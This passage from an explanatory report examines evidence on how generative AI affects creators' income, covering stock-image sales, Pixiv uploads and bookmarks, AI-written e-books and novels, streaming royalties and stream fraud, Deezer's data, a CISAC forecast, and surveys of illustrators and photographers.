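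Upwork's figures do not show how much artists earn from repairs, because they combine repairs with chatbot development, video production and other AI work. Even an hourly rate for repairs would not show whether an artist's income had fallen. If a publisher generates a cover and pays our illustrator £150 to fix the hands and lettering, instead of £600 for a commission, and the repair takes a quarter of the time, her hourly rate stays the same. But she needs four such jobs to earn what the commission would have paid.

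## Stock images and online art platforms

Stock photographers and most artists on Pixiv, unlike freelancers working on commission, make pictures before anyone has agreed to pay. They hope that somebody will later license a picture or like it enough to subscribe. AI can cost them money even if no client decides to replace them, because thousands of new pictures now appear beside theirs in the same search results. Two studies measure this effect, one using sales and the other using uploads and attention.

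### A stock-image site that admitted AI to some categories

Goldberg and Lam studied one of the largest stock-image sites, which offers almost half a billion images and videos. Its buyers are mainly businesses, bloggers and journalists, who pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. On a $30 plan for ten images, artists earn about $1 each time a buyer uses one of their images.

In December 2022 the site announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site kept AI images out of "editorial" content, which includes pictures of real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns. The labels are probably reliable, because the site suspends sellers who hide their use of AI, and they would gain little by lying since every image costs the same.

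Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a small market and collected 1,841 of them, containing about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. The comparison group was the 395 brand keywords, such as "Starbucks" or "Chanel", for which the site banned AI images. The site allowed AI images for the remaining keywords, such as "tennis ball".

The two groups differed even before AI, when 82% of new images in the brand markets sold, compared with 24% in the others. Uploads and sales followed similar trends in both groups before the announcement, as the method requires, but later events could still have affected them differently. For example, a company that starts making its own pictures with Midjourney no longer needs to buy a photo of a tennis ball, but it may still need a real photo of a Starbucks. Some of the estimated loss may therefore come from buyers who switched to outside generators.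 That would still be substitution harm, but the site's new policy would not have caused it. Goldberg and Lam think such switching is uncommon, because buyers mainly pay the site for reliable sourcing and clear rights.

### More sales in total, fewer for non-AI images

Goldberg and Lam revised their estimates in 2026. Goldberg's website lists the new version as conditionally accepted by the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The table compares the 2025 results with the Ryan Institute's summary of the new ones.

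| Change in markets open to AI | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active non-AI artists | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column converts the paper's logarithmic estimates into ordinary percentages. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) gives the unconverted estimates, so its increases are smaller, at 78% in images and 39% in sales.

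In the 2026 results, for every 100 sales that would have happened without AI, there were about 182, of which 72 were non-AI images and 110 were AI images. That is 28 fewer non-AI sales than there would have been without AI, or about one lost for every four AI sales. This ratio is rough because an average of percentage changes can give a keyword with few sales as much weight as a popular one. The 2025 version also includes an estimate in numbers of sales, in which the average keyword gained about 7 AI sales a month and lost about 3.5 non-AI sales, or one lost for every two AI sales.

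The number of active non-AI artists fell by about as much as non-AI sales, so the average remaining artist sold about as many images as the average artist would have without AI. But non-AI production fell by only 15%, so the average remaining artist made about 20% more images for the same number of sales. The artists who left were probably weaker sellers, so many of those who stayed must have sold less than they otherwise would have. The artists counted as leaving also include those who switched entirely to AI, and some of them may be earning more than before.

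Goldberg and Lam count an image as one sale if it has sold at least once. They could not see how often it sold, or exactly when. A photograph counts as one sale whether buyers license it 200 times or 50, so the 28% fall does not directly measure lost revenue. The count could also exaggerate the growth in total sales, because it rises if buyers spread the same number of purchases over more images. They argue, however, that most images that sell do so only once, because buyers prefer pictures nobody else has used.

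The estimated growth in total sales also depends on when images are assumed to sell. In the 2025 version, the researchers assumed that an image sold in the month the artist published it. When they instead spread sales over later months, the growth shrank from 48% to 13%, while non-AI sales still fell by about a third. The evidence for crowd-out is therefore stronger than the evidence for market expansion.

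Some of the decline began before the site's AI policy took effect. In the six months after the announcement, the number of new non-AI images fell by 14% and the number of active non-AI artists by 16%. Some artists may have left in protest or because they expected to lose sales, and customers may already have been switching to outside generators.

Artists in small markets kept more of their sales. In the 2025 version, non-AI sales fell by 23% in keywords with fewer than about 374 images, and by 38% in larger ones. Legal requirements seem to have helped less. The site requires a signed release for any picture that shows a person's likeness, which may be hard to provide for an AI image. Artists cut non-AI production by 17% in keywords dominated by pictures of people, compared with 23% elsewhere. But non-AI sales fell by almost the same amount, 32% in those keywords and 31% elsewhere.

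### Measuring the quality and variety of images

Goldberg and Lam measured the content of the pictures with *image embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to describe each picture. Similar pictures get similar lists, so the distance between two lists measures how different the pictures are. The study used a Google network that produces more than 1,000 numbers per picture. The network handles text as well as images, so it can distinguish a smiling businessman from a frowning one even when the photographs look much alike.

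To measure quality in the 2025 version, the researchers trained a second model to predict from an image's embedding and tags whether it would sell. They trained it only on images from before AI-generated work appeared on the site. An image's quality score is its predicted chance of selling. Given one image that sold and one that did not, the model gives the sold image the higher score about 72% of the time.

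This score is higher for pictures that resemble earlier bestsellers. It may not reflect faults peculiar to AI, such as a hand with six fingers, because few of the older pictures used to train the model had such faults.

In the 2026 version, quality rose by 10% overall and by 2% among non-AI images. The 2025 estimates imply increases of about 1% and 0.2%. A gap that large suggests that the researchers changed the measure or its scale, so the 10% does not mean that a typical picture became 10% better. Goldberg and Lam think that quality rose among non-AI images because weaker artists left, so that increase doesn't show that artists improved.

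To measure variety, the researchers averaged the embeddings of each keyword's pre-AI pictures, then measured how far new pictures were from that average and how widely those distances varied. In 2025 they found that this spread grew by about 6% overall but shrank by about 4% among non-AI images, and concluded that AI had made the selection more varied. The 2026 version is more cautious, finding that AI images cluster heavily around a few kinds of picture, which could limit their value to buyers.

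### Uploads and bookmarks on Pixiv

Kim and colleagues collected 10.5 million Pixiv posts from April 2021 to March 2023, but had no sales data. They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before NovelAI launched its image generator in October 2022. By November, about 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. Most of the AI-generated pictures came from newcomers. Newcomers who mainly used AI posted about 15 illustrations a month, compared with 1.6 for the average established illustrator.

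After the launch, established illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The most prolific 1% of illustrators, who had posted at least 12 pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15%. The less productive half posted about 7% more, and the researchers speculate that this was because some used AI for sketches or details. Studies of the image-sharing sites DeviantArt and Unsplash found larger falls, but those studies followed more popular or professional artists.

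Kim and colleagues also looked at commercial artists, defined as those who had linked to a paid subscription, shop or similar site in more than half of their posts. Uploads by commercial illustrators fell by 14.3% relative to uploads by commercial comic artists. Among other artists, illustrators' uploads fell by 9.4% relative to comic artists'. At first sight, AI seems to have discouraged commercial artists more than others.

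However, the larger gap comes from a rise among commercial comic artists, who uploaded about 12% more than other comic artists after the launch. Commercial illustrators also uploaded about 6% more than other illustrators. The 14.3% figure is therefore poor evidence that artists who sold their work cut back more than hobbyists did.

The evidence on attention is stronger. Pixiv users can bookmark pictures to save them, and the site records when they do. Bookmarks per illustration fell by between 28.5% and 32.4% relative to comics. A drop this large could reduce an illustrator's income even if she draws as much as before.

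AI pictures may not account for all of this loss. AI illustrations posted within the previous three months received an average of 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for non-AI ones. If AI made 22% of new illustrations and users bookmarked the same total number as before, AI would have taken about a fifth of the bookmarks on new illustrations, which is less than the measured fall. This calculation assumes that newcomers' AI pictures did as well as those of established artists, which may be wrong. Another possible explanation for the gap is that comics gained some of the attention that illustrations lost.

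### Franchises that attracted more AI pictures

Most pictures on Pixiv are fan art of existing games, comics and animated series. Kim and colleagues used this to test whether artists lost more where they faced more AI competition. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations posted by newcomers after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations posted before it. A ratio of 0.5 means one new AI picture for every two pictures that artists used to post. The video game *Genshin Impact* had the highest ratio, while Pokémon had a fairly low one. The researchers suggest that franchises differ because of the available training data, the owners' willingness to enforce their rights, and whether somebody has built a specialised model.

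Bookmarks fell much more in franchises with more AI pictures. The estimated slope implies that illustrations in a franchise with an AI-picture ratio of 0.5 lost about 45% more of their bookmarks than those in a franchise with no AI pictures. The equivalent difference for uploads is about 7% and could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.075).

This comparison helps rule out a general decline in illustration as the cause of the lost attention. Other causes remain possible because newcomers chose which franchises to draw, and they may have preferred those where interest in single pictures, as opposed to comics, was already changing.

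### Moves into new subjects and niches

Some illustrators responded to AI by changing their subjects or labels. Each picture has tags that describe it, such as "black hair" or "school uniform", and Kim and colleagues identified the tags that AI users favoured. Before the launch, these favoured tags made up about 20% of the tags used by the most exposed 15% of illustrators. That share then fell by about two percentage points.

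The most exposed illustrators also worked on more franchises. An artist who had drawn only Pokémon characters might add some from *Naruto*, so that a surge of AI pictures in one franchise would not affect all her work. The average increase relative to less exposed illustrators was 0.06 franchises a month, or about one extra for every 17 artists.

Both changes are small, and some of each might have happened anyway. The researchers identified the most exposed illustrators by the tags and franchises they had used before the launch. A group chosen for unusually heavy use of certain tags tends to move back towards the average afterwards. Less exposed illustrators did move the other way, using more of the tags that AI users favoured. An artist can also drop a tag without changing what she draws.

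In the 2026 version of their study, Goldberg and Lam find that non-AI production on the stock-image site moved into niches. This could protect some sales, since non-AI images lost less in small markets, but artists may not earn much there. Before AI, the median keyword outside the brand markets had five sales and eight active artists a month. AI sellers can enter niches too. In the 2025 version, the number of new images rose by about 160% in small markets and 85% in large ones.

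### Lost attention, income and newer tools

A fall in uploads or bookmarks does not directly measure lost income. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that revenue from character drawings on Mihuashi rose by about three-quarters relative to wallpapers after the NovelAI leak. Pixiv artists also sell through other sites, and an illustrator might post less because she is busy with paid work. The fall in bookmarks makes that less likely to be the general explanation, but Kim and colleagues did not observe artists' earnings.

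Comic artists were also partly exposed to AI, so the true fall in illustrators' uploads may be larger than 10.1%. It may be smaller if illustrators or their audiences moved to comics.

The comparison also depends on the 2022 generator's difficulty keeping a character consistent between pictures. Kim and colleagues twice asked NovelAI for the same character in a business suit playing a guitar. The two pictures had different guitar straps, pickups and shirt buttons, which would look wrong in a comic. Today's tools keep characters consistent far better, so comics now face much more AI competition. Repeating the study today might show little difference between illustrators and comic artists, even if both groups were losing work.

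Both studies measure the effects of much weaker generators than artists now face. The Pixiv data cover only six months after the launch, ending in March 2023 because Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed its AI filters that May. The data in Goldberg and Lam (2025) run into 2024, long enough to show that buyers would pay for AI images, but they also predate the current tools. Better generators could both bring in more buyers and take more sales from non-AI artists, so the 82% rise in total sales and the 28% fall in non-AI sales are not reliable figures for today.

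### What buyers and viewers gained

Goldberg and Lam provide good evidence that some buyers benefited. Image prices did not change, and buyers chose AI images in large numbers even though non-AI images were available. In the 2025 version of the paper, the average quality score of the images they bought also rose. Buyers who wanted non-AI images probably gained less, because the quality of the non-AI images sold did not measurably change and their sales became concentrated among fewer artists.

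The 82% increase in sales does not measure how much buyers benefited. Many pay for a monthly allowance of images, so some may have used more of an allowance they had already bought. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to know how much buyers valued the new images, or at least how their subscription spending changed.

Pixiv viewers can look at most pictures for free, so their benefit is harder to measure. The 63 bookmarks a month on recent AI illustrations show that many people liked them enough to save them. But Kim and colleagues did not estimate whether viewers enjoyed the site more overall. Some viewers may have bookmarked an AI picture in place of an artist's drawing they would have liked just as much.

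## Books and music: more works competing for limited sales

Self-published novelists and most musicians, like stock photographers, offer finished works alongside everyone else's, and AI has greatly increased the number of works available. For books, two 2026 studies measure the effects on readers and other authors. The evidence on music is more limited, mainly upload and listening figures from one streaming service and a much-quoted forecast of creators' losses.

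### New e-books on Amazon

Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of e-books released on Amazon each month tripled between 2022 and late 2025. In the May 2026 version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, they traced the increase to AI. They took a random sample of 48,193 books and ran a 1,000-word preview of each through Pangram, software that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. If Pangram flagged any part of the preview as AI-written, they counted the book as an AI book.

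| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | New e-books without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | Near zero | About 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

The last column is the number of new e-books multiplied by the share without AI text. AI books account for about nine-tenths of the growth in new e-books between 2022 and 2025, while the number of other books changed fairly little.

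The researchers had no sales data for these books, so they measured usage by the number of reader ratings. Ratings follow sales only loosely. In older data that included both, their correlation reached about 0.6 seven months after publication.

AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Most of that gap reflects differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. More than 40% of books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by authors who had published earlier. Among those earlier authors, the less successful ones used AI more. For the same author, a 2025 book with AI text received about 29% fewer ratings than one without.

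Authors who had started before 2023 also began publishing more in 2024. The May abstract concluded that AI "has not displaced" them. The latest abstract claims more narrowly that they increased their releases while keeping their non-AI output stable. The evidence supports the newer claim better because it measures how many books they released, not how much they earned.

### How much readers gained

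To estimate the benefit to readers, Reimers and Waldfogel used a *nested logit* model, which infers how much people value products from what they choose. Each reader in the model gives every new book a score with three parts: the book's general appeal, her liking for new books as a group, and her particular taste for that one. She chooses the book with the highest score, or none if nothing scores better than not buying. The total benefit to readers is proportional to

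ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

where δ is a book's general appeal, Σ adds up all the books on offer, and σ is a number between 0 and 1. When σ is close to 1, new books are near-perfect substitutes for one another, so an extra book adds little.

The researchers calculated this benefit for each year's new books, with and without the AI books. Using a σ of 0.443 from their earlier research, they found that AI books raised the benefit by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 increase would be 9.8% if σ were 0.25 and 3.2% if it were 0.75.

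The model calculates each book's appeal from how many people used it, so these gains depend almost entirely on σ and the AI books' share of usage. A 7.2% gain implies that AI books received about 12% of the usage of 2025 releases, although they made up 53% of the titles.

The model also implies some substitution harm. Without the AI books, some of their readers would choose another new book and the rest would choose none. In the model, AI books reduce usage of the other 2025 releases by about 5% with σ at 0.443, 3% with σ at 0.25, and 9% with σ at 0.75. Reimers and Waldfogel do not report these figures, which come from the model's assumptions and not from any observed loss of sales.

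Their estimate of the benefit has shrunk considerably. In the January 2026 version, before they had tested individual books for AI text, they calculated that AI could eventually raise readers' benefit by a quarter to a half. The latest abstract gives no percentage and says AI books raised that benefit "only modestly".

### Sales of 14,419 self-published novels

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Xinyue Liu, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had actual sales data for *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction, including romance, fantasy, crime and science fiction, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They left out books with almost no sales. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, rather than a short preview. None of the books had a disclosure about whether it contained AI text.

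The researchers compared sales during each book's launch window, which covers any pre-orders and the first 90 days after release.

| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Novels with more than 25% AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026. Their share of the whole genre-fiction market must be smaller, because the sample excludes books released before 2023, which people still buy.

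A few of the AI novels sold very well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000. By contrast, Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year and sold about 50,000 copies in total, an average of roughly 250 per book.

Even if most AI novels are bad, they can reduce human authors' sales by making their books harder to find. In Rogelberg (2026), *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, Chakrabarty suggests that a little-known author's novel may no longer appear among Amazon's related books when many AI titles match the same search terms. This is plausible, but the researchers could see only sales ranks, not Amazon's recommendations.

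Many readers may also not realise they are choosing AI text. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, mostly non-fiction, and found that only 4.4% raised a suspicion of AI authorship. Among reviews of books about generative AI, the figure was 35%, though there were only 37 such reviews.

### Why the catalogue figures are misleading

The novels study found that the catalogue of released books was 38.3 times as large in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023. Over the same period, the number of books selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by about 54%.

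Most of this could have happened without AI. The study counts only books released since January 2023, so its catalogue starts empty. At a constant release rate, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold over the 13 quarters from the start of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. The 38.3-fold increase means that the average quarter had about 2.9 times as many releases as the first, which is still rapid growth but far less than the 38.3-fold figure suggests.

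Average revenue per book would also fall as the catalogue aged. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter, $200 in its second and $100 in every quarter after that. The average is $1,000 in the first quarter. By the thirteenth, 1,300 novels are selling and together earn $230,000, an average of $177. That is an 82% drop, even though each author earns as much from a novel as she would have three years earlier.

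The 54% fall is therefore not evidence that AI reduced anyone's income. Some reports have also misreported the numbers. Rogelberg describes the result as a fall in revenue per book sold, but revenue per copy rose by about 22%, because the number of copies sold grew 7.3-fold and revenue grew more. Holloway's *What the Viral Study of AI … Really Sets Out to Do* gives the 19.2-fold increase in titles as "almost 20 percent".

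### Launch revenue for novels without AI text

The launch-window comparison avoids this problem because it gives every novel the same time on sale. Among novels without AI text that sold at least one copy, average launch revenue fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the remaining group, which contains fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction. Since this comparison leaves out AI novels, their weak sales cannot have pulled the average down.

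The fall could still have causes other than AI, such as competition among human authors. The sample contains about 9,070 novels without AI text, an average of nearly 700 per quarter, while its first quarter had only about 376 novels of any kind. So even without AI books, far more new novels were competing for readers. Reimers and Waldfogel's count of non-AI releases grew much less over these years, which suggests either that genre fiction is unusual or that the sales data cover recent books more fully.

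The mix of authors may also have changed. If many of the 2025 novels came from beginners with no following, average revenue would fall even if established novelists earned as much as before. The researchers could test this by comparing launches by the same author in different years. One self-published author, Jess Michaels, reports a steep drop in her sales as ChatGPT improved, according to Holloway, but a single case can't show whether AI caused the drop.

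Timing also complicates the explanation. Launch revenue rose in 2024 for novels with and without AI text, even though AI's share of releases was growing, and did not fall until 2025. More years of data would help show whether that fall was the start of a lasting decline.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general downturn is unlikely because revenue rose in the fantasy group, where AI text appeared last and was least common. This supports their explanation, but fantasy is only one of eight genre groups and may have become more popular for unrelated reasons. They also find that novels without AI text held 88% of the top 25 sales ranks where AI releases were rarest and 63% where they were most common. Some of that difference would be expected anyway, because novels without AI text make up a smaller share of the available books where AI releases are common.

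The researchers rightly call their comparisons "associational", because they have good evidence that newer novels without AI text earned less at launch but weaker evidence that AI was the reason. The revenue figures measure what customers spent before Amazon took its commission, so they don't show what authors earned.

One of the five largest publishers supplied the sales data under an agreement that prohibits their public release, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Large publishers have a stake in whether courts count market dilution by AI works as harm under copyright law, though that doesn't make the data wrong.

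### Rare phrases from earlier books

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether successful AI novels borrow more language from existing books. They looked for strings of at least five words that appeared in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture." They then calculated how much of each novel consisted of such phrases.

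| Group | Share of text in rare phrases |
|---|---|
| 50 highest-earning novels with over 25% AI text | 45.0% |
| 50 highest-earning novels without AI text | 37.7% |
| 200 award-winning or nominated literary books | 19.1% |

Among the 200 top-earning AI novels, the overlap rose by 7.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in revenue. Overlap and revenue had no clear relationship in novels without AI text, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

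Bestsellers without AI text also scored about 38%, and AI novels scored seven points higher. Most of the overlap therefore probably comes from long-standing conventions of genre fiction, such as describing a character's stomach as flipping. *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass's summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, overstates these results when it says that "the degree of copying is high".

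Even those seven points don't show that a model copied the phrases from its training data. The test measures overlap with all indexed books together, and the researchers note that some of the matching text may not be human writing, so two AI novels could match each other. If later work traced the phrases to particular novels in a training set, it would connect training harm with substitution harm, because the same copying would have helped produce the competing book.

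### Whether the two book studies conflict

Reimers and Waldfogel find that established authors kept writing, while Chakrabarty and colleagues find that novels without AI text earned less. Both can be true, because an author can publish as many novels as before and earn less from each.

Their figures for AI's share of new books, 53% and 20%, also differ because they measure different things. Reimers and Waldfogel included travel guides, self-help and other categories where AI text is more common than in fiction. They also counted books that hardly anyone buys, and classed a book as AI if Pangram flagged any of its preview. The two studies' figures for usage and sales are much closer, with AI books receiving about 12% of the usage of 2025 releases in one study and 12% of launch sales from 2023 to early 2026 in the other.

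Reimers and Waldfogel find that the average number of ratings for books without AI text stayed roughly constant through 2025, which doesn't fit easily with a fall in launch revenue across most fiction genres. But they cover all kinds of e-books, and they had to project how many ratings a 2025 release would have after six years. Their model implies a loss of around 5%, which could easily go unnoticed in such a measure. Revenue may also have fallen for fiction but not for other categories.

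Neither study follows the same authors' total income before and after AI.

### How AI tracks reduce musicians' royalties

Streaming services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer collect subscriptions and share part of the money with the people who supply the music. Under the *pro-rata* rule, which *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) describes, the service puts this money into a royalty pool and divides it according to each artist's share of streams:

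payment to an artist = royalty pool × (artist's streams ÷ total streams)

Suppose the pool is $1 million a month and human musicians receive all 250 million streams, so they earn $0.004 per stream. AI tracks then take 3% of total streams.

| | Human streams | AI streams paid | Payment per stream | Paid to human musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tracks | 250 million | None | $0.00400 | $1,000,000 |
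| AI tracks add to listening | 250 million | 7.7 million | $0.00388 | $970,000 |
| AI tracks replace human ones | 242.5 million | 7.5 million | $0.00400 | $970,000 |

Human musicians lose $30,000 either way. If people play AI tracks on top of their usual music, each human stream earns less, so a musician could keep the same audience and still lose 3% of her royalties. If people play AI tracks instead of some of their usual music, the rate per stream stays the same but human musicians get fewer streams.

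The loss would disappear if AI music attracted enough new subscribers to increase the pool by about 3.1%. A photographer who sells individual licences isn't paid from a shared pool, so she loses money only if buyers stop choosing her pictures or she has to cut her price.

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription service, also pays authors from a shared fund, based on how many pages people read. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels without AI text had a smaller lead over AI novels in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited. The difference was 8.5 percentage points in share of sales. This is weak evidence that the fund caused the difference, because their data don't separate subscription reading from purchases and the comparison rests on only a few groups of genres.

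### Fake streams

People can also take money from a royalty pool by faking streams. A fraudster might pay $11 a month for an account and have a program play a new track every two minutes, day and night. That makes about 21,600 streams a month, worth $86 at $0.004 each, and the extra $75 comes out of other musicians' royalties. AI makes this easier by cheaply supplying thousands of tracks to spread the plays across, so that no single track gets a suspicious number.

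*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* recounts the case of Michael Smith, who uploaded AI-generated songs and used thousands of automated accounts to play them before police arrested him. Under the alternative user-centric rule, a service divides each subscriber's payment only among the artists that subscriber plays, so a fraudster could get back no more than his own $11 payment. The paper still defends the pro-rata rule, proving that artists do best by not faking streams as long as the technology for faking them is not too effective.

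Fraud differs from substitution harm because a program plays the AI tracks, and no listener has chosen them over human songs. Musicians still lose money, but the remedy is to catch the fake streams, because persuading people to prefer human music would not stop them.

### Uploads and listening on Deezer

The most detailed figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has used its own software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily* reports that uploads of these tracks rose from 10,000 a day that January to more than 50,000 a day in November, or 34% of all new music on the service. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports that they had reached 90,000 a day by July 2026, more than half of all uploads.

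AI tracks make up little of the listening on Deezer. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that they account for 1–3% of all streams, and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. If the true rate was 85%, genuine listening to AI tracks was only about 0.15–0.45% of all streams. In July 2026, Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés par IA* reported that AI tracks still made up a small share of listening.

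Deezer removes the fraudulent streams it detects before calculating royalties, which greatly reduces musicians' losses. In the example above, where AI tracks add to listening, human musicians lose $30,000 if every AI stream earns a payment, but about $4,600 if Deezer excludes 85% of those streams. The reduction depends on detecting the fraud, and nobody can count the fake streams that the software misses.

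The low listening figure may not apply to other services. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, and had excluded more than 42 million by October 2026 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). More people would probably play them on a service that recommended them. Deezer's figures also cover only tracks made entirely by AI, so they exclude songs with a human singer and an AI-generated backing.

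AI tracks make up half of Deezer's uploads but under 3% of its streams. These figures don't show that listeners reject AI music that strongly, because uploads are new tracks, while streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of hits. Most new human songs also get few plays. To compare their appeal, Deezer would need to publish streams for AI and human tracks released in the same month. The book studies are more informative on this point because they compare new books with other new books.

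Data from Deezer suggest that AI tracks can reach an audience even when most people believe they are avoiding them. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that Deezer's internal data show fully AI-generated music in 57% of people's playlists, while 74% of the streaming users it surveyed thought they had none. A playlist may count because of a single track, so the 57% does not measure how often people listen to AI music.

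### The CISAC forecast

CISAC forecast that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, far more than the losses Deezer's figures imply. The consultancy PMP Strategy prepared the forecast in 2024 by projecting how quickly the market for AI music would grow and how much human work it would replace. PMP expected AI music to take about 20% of streaming services' revenue by 2028, and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which license ready-made background music to film and video producers. It then estimated how much those losses would reduce creators' royalties.

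The result depends heavily on AI's projected share of streaming revenue, which is a guess. As an invented example, suppose creators would earn €90 from streaming and €10 from music libraries without AI. If AI takes 20% of streaming revenue and 60% of library revenue, creators lose €18 and €6, or 24% of the total. If AI takes only 3% of streaming revenue and the library share is unchanged, they lose €8.70.

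PMP's figure is a forecast, not a measurement of lost earnings. PMP could not observe earnings in 2028 or compare affected musicians with an unaffected group, and it had to assume how good AI music would become and how willingly listeners would accept it. The 24% loss is relative to what creators would otherwise have earned in 2028. If their revenue would have grown by 30% without AI, a 24% loss would leave them with almost as much as they had at the start of the forecast period.

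CISAC represents the societies that collect royalties for creators, so it has an interest in drawing attention to large losses. Its forecast could still be right. For that, AI music would need a much larger share of listening than it has on Deezer, but other services may recommend it more freely, and the tools are improving quickly. Deezer's figures also don't cover music libraries, where PMP expected AI to take the largest share. Goldberg and Lam's stock-image study may be the closest evidence for music libraries, since a producer looking for thirty seconds of background music, like a business looking for a picture of a tennis ball, often has little reason to care who made it.

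## Surveys of artists and national employment figures

Unlike sales records from a single platform, surveys and national statistics can in principle show whether an artist made up her losses elsewhere, because they cover more of her working life. But their results seem to conflict. About half of the UK illustrators and photographers who answered recent surveys said they had lost work to AI, while the main study of US artists' earnings found no general fall.

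### What artists report

In 2026 the UK's Association of Illustrators surveyed 549 illustrators. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that 46% had lost work because a client chose AI and more than half had seen their income fall. The share who had lost work was between 30% and 40% in 2025, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). It was probably 32%, the figure for illustrators in 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*.

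This increase doesn't necessarily mean that illustrators are losing work faster. If the question covers the whole period since image generators appeared, someone who first lost a job in 2024 still answers yes in 2026, so the share tends to rise every year. If both 2026 percentages describe all 549 respondents, some illustrators' income fell even though they hadn't lost a job to AI. Lower fees could be the reason, or the cause could be unrelated to AI. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) supports the first explanation by reporting that the survey also found "tighter budgets".

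About 600 of the Association of Photographers' roughly 3,000 professional members answered its survey in January 2026. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that 58% had lost commissioned work to AI, the same share as in 2025. The average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900. But the respondents' income rose by 10% over the year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*.

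The £34,900 average may come from very few people. PetaPixel gives the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", but the dollar figure fits £1.012 million, not £1,012 million. Dividing £1.012 million by £34,900 gives 29, which suggests that only 29 photographers put a number on their losses. With so few answers, one reported loss of £600,000 could explain nearly all of the increase since 2025.

PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports an estimated loss of £104.7 million across the association's membership. The estimate is the average loss of £34,900 multiplied by 3,000 members, so it assumes that every member lost the average amount, although 42% of respondents hadn't reported losing any work.

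Videomaker also reports that members licensed 65% fewer commissioned images, but its averages, 10,500 images per person in 2025 and 4,800 in 2026, imply a fall of 54%. The 65% matches the totals that PhotoWorkout gives, about 1.8 million images in 2025 and 628,000 in 2026. Dividing those totals by the averages suggests that about 170 photographers answered this question in 2025 and 130 in 2026, so part of the 65% fall comes from fewer people answering.

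The Freelance League of Japan ran a much larger survey, with 24,991 online responses from manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that 9.3% had lost between 10% and 50% of their income to AI over the past year, and another 2.7% had lost more than half. Far more, 88.6%, saw AI as a threat to their livelihood. If the other respondents lost nothing and everyone started with the same income, the group lost between about 2% and 7% of its total income.

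Only one of these surveys, *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), checked that respondents were professional artists. It recruited 35 people through a convention and trusted contacts, and 343 through online communities. The online recruits had to provide evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio. Of the 378 respondents, 54% said AI had reduced their income and 43% gave a neutral answer, while 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn.

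| Survey | Respondents | Recruitment | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 | Open call to UK illustrators | Lost work because a client chose AI? | 46% yes |
| Association of Photographers, January 2026 | About 600 | Members, 20% of whom replied | Lost commissioned work to AI? | 58% yes |
| Freelance League of Japan | 24,991 | Online | Income lost to AI in the past year? | 12% lost a tenth or more |
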